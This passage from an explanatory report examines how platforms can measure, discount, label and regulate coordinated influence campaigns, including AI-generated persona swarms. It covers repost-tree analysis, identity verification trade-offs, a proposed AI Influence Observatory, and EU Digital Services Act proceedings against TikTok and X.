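The first uses the tree of reposts from a single message. It counts the ordinary accounts that reposted directly from coordinated ones, then divides this by the highest count the same number of coordinated accounts could have achieved anywhere in the tree. Suppose six accounts repost a message from its author, and four more repost it from one of those six. Two coordinated accounts would reach the most ordinary accounts, nine, if they were the author and the account with four reposts. If they were actually the account with four reposts and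 another with none, they reached four, or 44 per cent of the maximum.

For large trees, an algorithm finds the optimum by working up from the ends of the branches. At each account, it calculates the best result for every possible number of coordinated accounts in the branch below, first assuming the account itself is coordinated and then assuming it isn't. Its running time grows in proportion to nk² for a tree of n accounts, k of them coordinated, so it is practical for trees with thousands of accounts.

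Di Marco and colleagues applied it to 4,116 cascades from a collection of 11 million tweets about the 2019 British general election. Coordinated accounts sometimes came close to the optimum in small cascades, but typically achieved only about 10 per cent of it in larger cascades with more coordinated accounts.

The second method needs only a record of who retweeted whom. Finding the best seeds in such a network is computationally hard, so the researchers compared the coordinated accounts with two simpler choices, a random set of the same size and a set from the network's densely connected core. The core is found by repeatedly removing the accounts with the fewest links. In the simulation, each newly active account had one chance to activate each account that had retweeted it, usually with a 30 per cent probability of success.

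On networks from state-backed operations that Twitter had removed, the operations' real accounts often did about as well as accounts from the core. Most of the Iranian operations did better, as did those from Ecuador and Cuba, while Russian, Chinese and Thai operations generally did worse. The number of accounts in an operation was only weakly correlated with how it compared with the core (0.14, not statistically significant). Platforms therefore have reason to look at where accounts are in the network before deciding which to investigate first.

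The contrast with the British results probably comes from the data. When Di Marco and colleagues built trees from the state-backed networks and applied the first method, most operations again came close to the optimum. The British accounts had only behaved alike, so some may have been ordinary activists, whereas Twitter had identified the state-backed accounts as part of operations. However, the datasets contain fuller posting histories for operation accounts than for genuine users, which may make the operations look better connected than they were.

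Neither method estimates how far a message would have spread without the coordinated accounts. Both leave out social reinforcement. In a repost tree, placing two coordinated accounts next to each other wastes a link, whereas a complex contagion may spread only if they are close together. Both methods work only after a message has spread, so they can help a platform learn from a campaign but can't guide its decisions in the first few hours.

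### Making fake sources count for less

A platform can limit how often new accounts post, how many people they follow or how widely it recommends them. As the earlier figures for fake followers showed, cutting each fake account's real followers from ten to one cuts the number of people who follow at least two fake accounts by a factor of about 75. The evidence that such limits work is indirect. Verdolotti et al. (2026), in *If It Looks Like a User*, cite simulations in which small obstacles to sharing curbed misinformation, but those obstacles applied to everyone, not just new accounts. An operator can also avoid the limits by waiting for accounts to age. The limits also restrict genuine newcomers, including people who join a platform to discuss a particular event.

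Schroeder and colleagues, in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, propose that platforms discount synthetic engagement when they rank posts and share revenue. They give no formula, but survey statisticians have one for a similar problem. If n accounts behave alike with an average correlation of ρ, they contain about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent accounts. A hundred accounts with a correlation of 0.5 would count as about two. A hundred members of a real fan club with a correlation of 0.1 would count as about nine, so the discount would also cost genuine groups much of their weight. It would do nothing about people who already follow several of the fake accounts, because they would still see each one post.

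For those people, a platform would have to reveal the connection. Schroeder and colleagues suggest optional "AI shields" that label posts likely to come from a swarm, explain why, and let users hide them or move them down the feed. A notice that five accounts probably share an operator could lead users to count them as one source instead of five. That might prevent adoption by someone with a threshold of two, even if the posts stay up.

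Nobody has tested these defenses on a real campaign, and the language-model agents that discounted unreliable peers are a poor guide to what people would do. If most of the accounts a platform flags are genuine, the labels would mostly discredit real people. Operators could make this worse by reporting their opponents as bots. Some operators may welcome exposure, because it spreads doubt about who is real.

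### Checking people and labelling text

Limiting each person to one verified account would make the number of accounts a better guide to the number of people. It would also make a thousand personas harder to run, although an operator could still hire people or hijack their accounts. Schroeder and colleagues consider stronger proof of identity one of the most promising defences, but they also warn that millions of people online lack identification, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that dissidents and whistleblowers may be in danger if anyone can connect them to their posts.

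Their compromise is to let people prove that they are human and still post anonymously. Cryptography can in principle separate the proof from the person's name, and periodic checks would make stolen accounts less useful. They also suggest symbolic subscription fees, but a dollar per account would cost the operator of 1,000 accounts only $1,000, compared with the $600,000 annual budget in one of the Rybar-linked proposals.

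Weak verification may be worse than none if users trust it. X sold blue checkmarks without sufficiently checking who ran the accounts, according to Leibniz-HBI's *EU Proceedings Against X*. Users may be more likely to mistake two fake accounts for two independent people if both have checkmarks.

Labels for AI-written content are a weak defence against false agreement, because they identify how a post was produced but not whether its author is independent. They would miss a campaign's paid human writers and flag a real supporter who used a model to translate a post. Schroeder and colleagues point out that openly disclosed AI tools can help people take part in politics despite a language barrier or a lack of time. Labels may help with forged recordings, such as the one about La Paz's water supply, since the forgery itself is the deception.

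### Sharing evidence and the proposed observatory

An AI company may see one user request posts for six accounts, and a platform may see that the same device controls them. Sharing these clues can make a case much stronger, sometimes before anyone has posted. OpenAI's tip to Anthropic about the Kenyan operator shows that sharing can work, but not how often it does. However, prompts can contain private information, and one company's mistake can lead several others to ban the same innocent person. When operators run models on their own computers, AI companies have no record of the requests to share.

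Schroeder and colleagues want to extend this cooperation through an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of academic groups, non-governmental organisations and international institutions. It would standardise evidence, give approved researchers a protected place to analyse data, and combine technical findings with reports from journalists, civil society and whistleblowers. An impartial international body could investigate severe cross-border cases and publish verified reports, which national regulators could use to justify penalties.

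The observatory would probably be too slow to stop most campaigns before they reach critical mass, since verification takes time. It could still help platforms recognise a returning operator, and its published cases could give researchers newer material for testing detectors than the old Twitter operations.

Other proposals aim to change platforms' incentives. Fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising money, so Schroeder and colleagues doubt that voluntary measures will be enough. They propose constant monitoring for coordination, public audits of that monitoring, published figures for bot traffic, and no revenue from content spread by malicious swarms. App stores and advertising markets could exclude platforms that don't comply. Simulated swarms would test the detectors, although simulated conversations have so far been a poor substitute for real ones.

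Schroeder and colleagues also raise the strongest objection themselves, which is that politicians are among the main sources of manipulation and might control the defences. A government could use mandatory detection to punish a platform it dislikes, or label its opponents a swarm. The risk is greatest with their proposal for defensive AI agents that answer a campaign with labelled counter-messages. They would allow these agents only with independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as manipulation. They would also have monitors judge whether accounts are authentic and independent, rather than which opinions are true. This limits the monitors' power, but someone still has to decide how much coordination is too much.

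### Sparing a genuine movement

Genuine movements often begin with a close-knit group whose members encourage one another, as the early users of political hashtags did. They can also be as fragile as a campaign. With 15 scattered supporters in the community of 10,000, a movement has roughly a 72 per cent chance of spreading to nearly everyone. If the platform wrongly suspends five of them at the start, the chance falls to about 20 per cent. The same mistake after thirteen rounds would hardly matter. Wrongful suspensions therefore do the most damage early on, when intervention is most effective and the platform has the least evidence.

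A dense group of accounts posting the same message should therefore be a reason to investigate, not to remove the posts or accounts. Signs of common control would be stronger evidence. These include shared login details, invented identities or a prompt that assigns the posts to different personas. A platform can also ask the holders of suspected accounts to prove privately that they are different people. Members of a real group could usually do so, if the check doesn't expose them to their government. While it waits for proof, the platform could stop recommending the posts to strangers but leave them visible to followers, so a local movement keeps the contacts it already has.

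A platform that confirms a campaign can remove the operator's accounts without deleting posts by real people who agree with them, since those people hold the opinion themselves, wherever they first came across it. Schroeder and colleagues would also require platforms to disclose promptly when they flag an account for coordination, and to provide a way to correct false positives. A successful appeal that takes a month may still come too late for a movement near critical mass.

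If people stop trusting strangers online, real movements could suffer even without mistaken removals. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a co-author of the swarm paper, warns in UBC's *Swarms of coordinated AI bots can flood online communities and threaten democracy* (2026) that this loss of trust could favour celebrities and make it harder for grassroots messages to gain attention.

### What European law requires

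The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms to act "expeditiously" against illegal content but sets no fixed deadline. It replaced stricter national rules, such as a German law that gave platforms 24 hours to remove obviously illegal posts. France's Constitutional Council had struck down a similar law, partly because the deadline left no time for a judge to decide.

Many posts in an influence operation are legal, so Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act matter more than its rules on illegal content. They require very large platforms to assess risks to elections and public debate, including risks from fake accounts and automation, and to take reasonable measures to reduce them. The act lets platforms choose most of those measures.

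Romania held a presidential election on 24 November 2024. By 17 December, the European Commission had demanded information from TikTok, ordered it to preserve data and opened formal proceedings, according to DSA Observatory's *TikTok and the Romanian elections*. The proceedings partly concern whether TikTok did enough to prevent coordinated manipulation of its recommendation system. The Diplomat Bucharest's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* (2024) reports that failing to do so would breach Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act.

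Three weeks is fast for a regulator but far too slow to stop a contagion before a vote. Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok's interference in Romania's cancelled 2024 elections* (2026) reports that the investigation was still open in January 2026, when two Romanian members of the European Parliament called the Commission's slowness a danger to democracy. By then, TikTok had taken steps to better detect and label political accounts and had announced a team of 120 experts for Romanian elections.

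The Commission has made more progress on transparency. It accepted TikTok's commitments to make its advertising archive easier to search. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* describes this as critical for detecting coordinated operations. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first fine under the Digital Services Act. According to The Star's *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations* (2026), the fine was for misleading checkmarks, inadequate transparency and failure to give researchers access to public data. None of these was a failure to stop a particular campaign. The US government has since announced that it will join Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the fine, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

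In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to improve its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The plan could restore some of the evidence outside researchers have lost. But X has until January 2027 to carry it out, and MLex's *X's action plan to remedy DSA breaches accepted by EU Commission* (2026) reports that the Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators, had found the plan inadequate overall.
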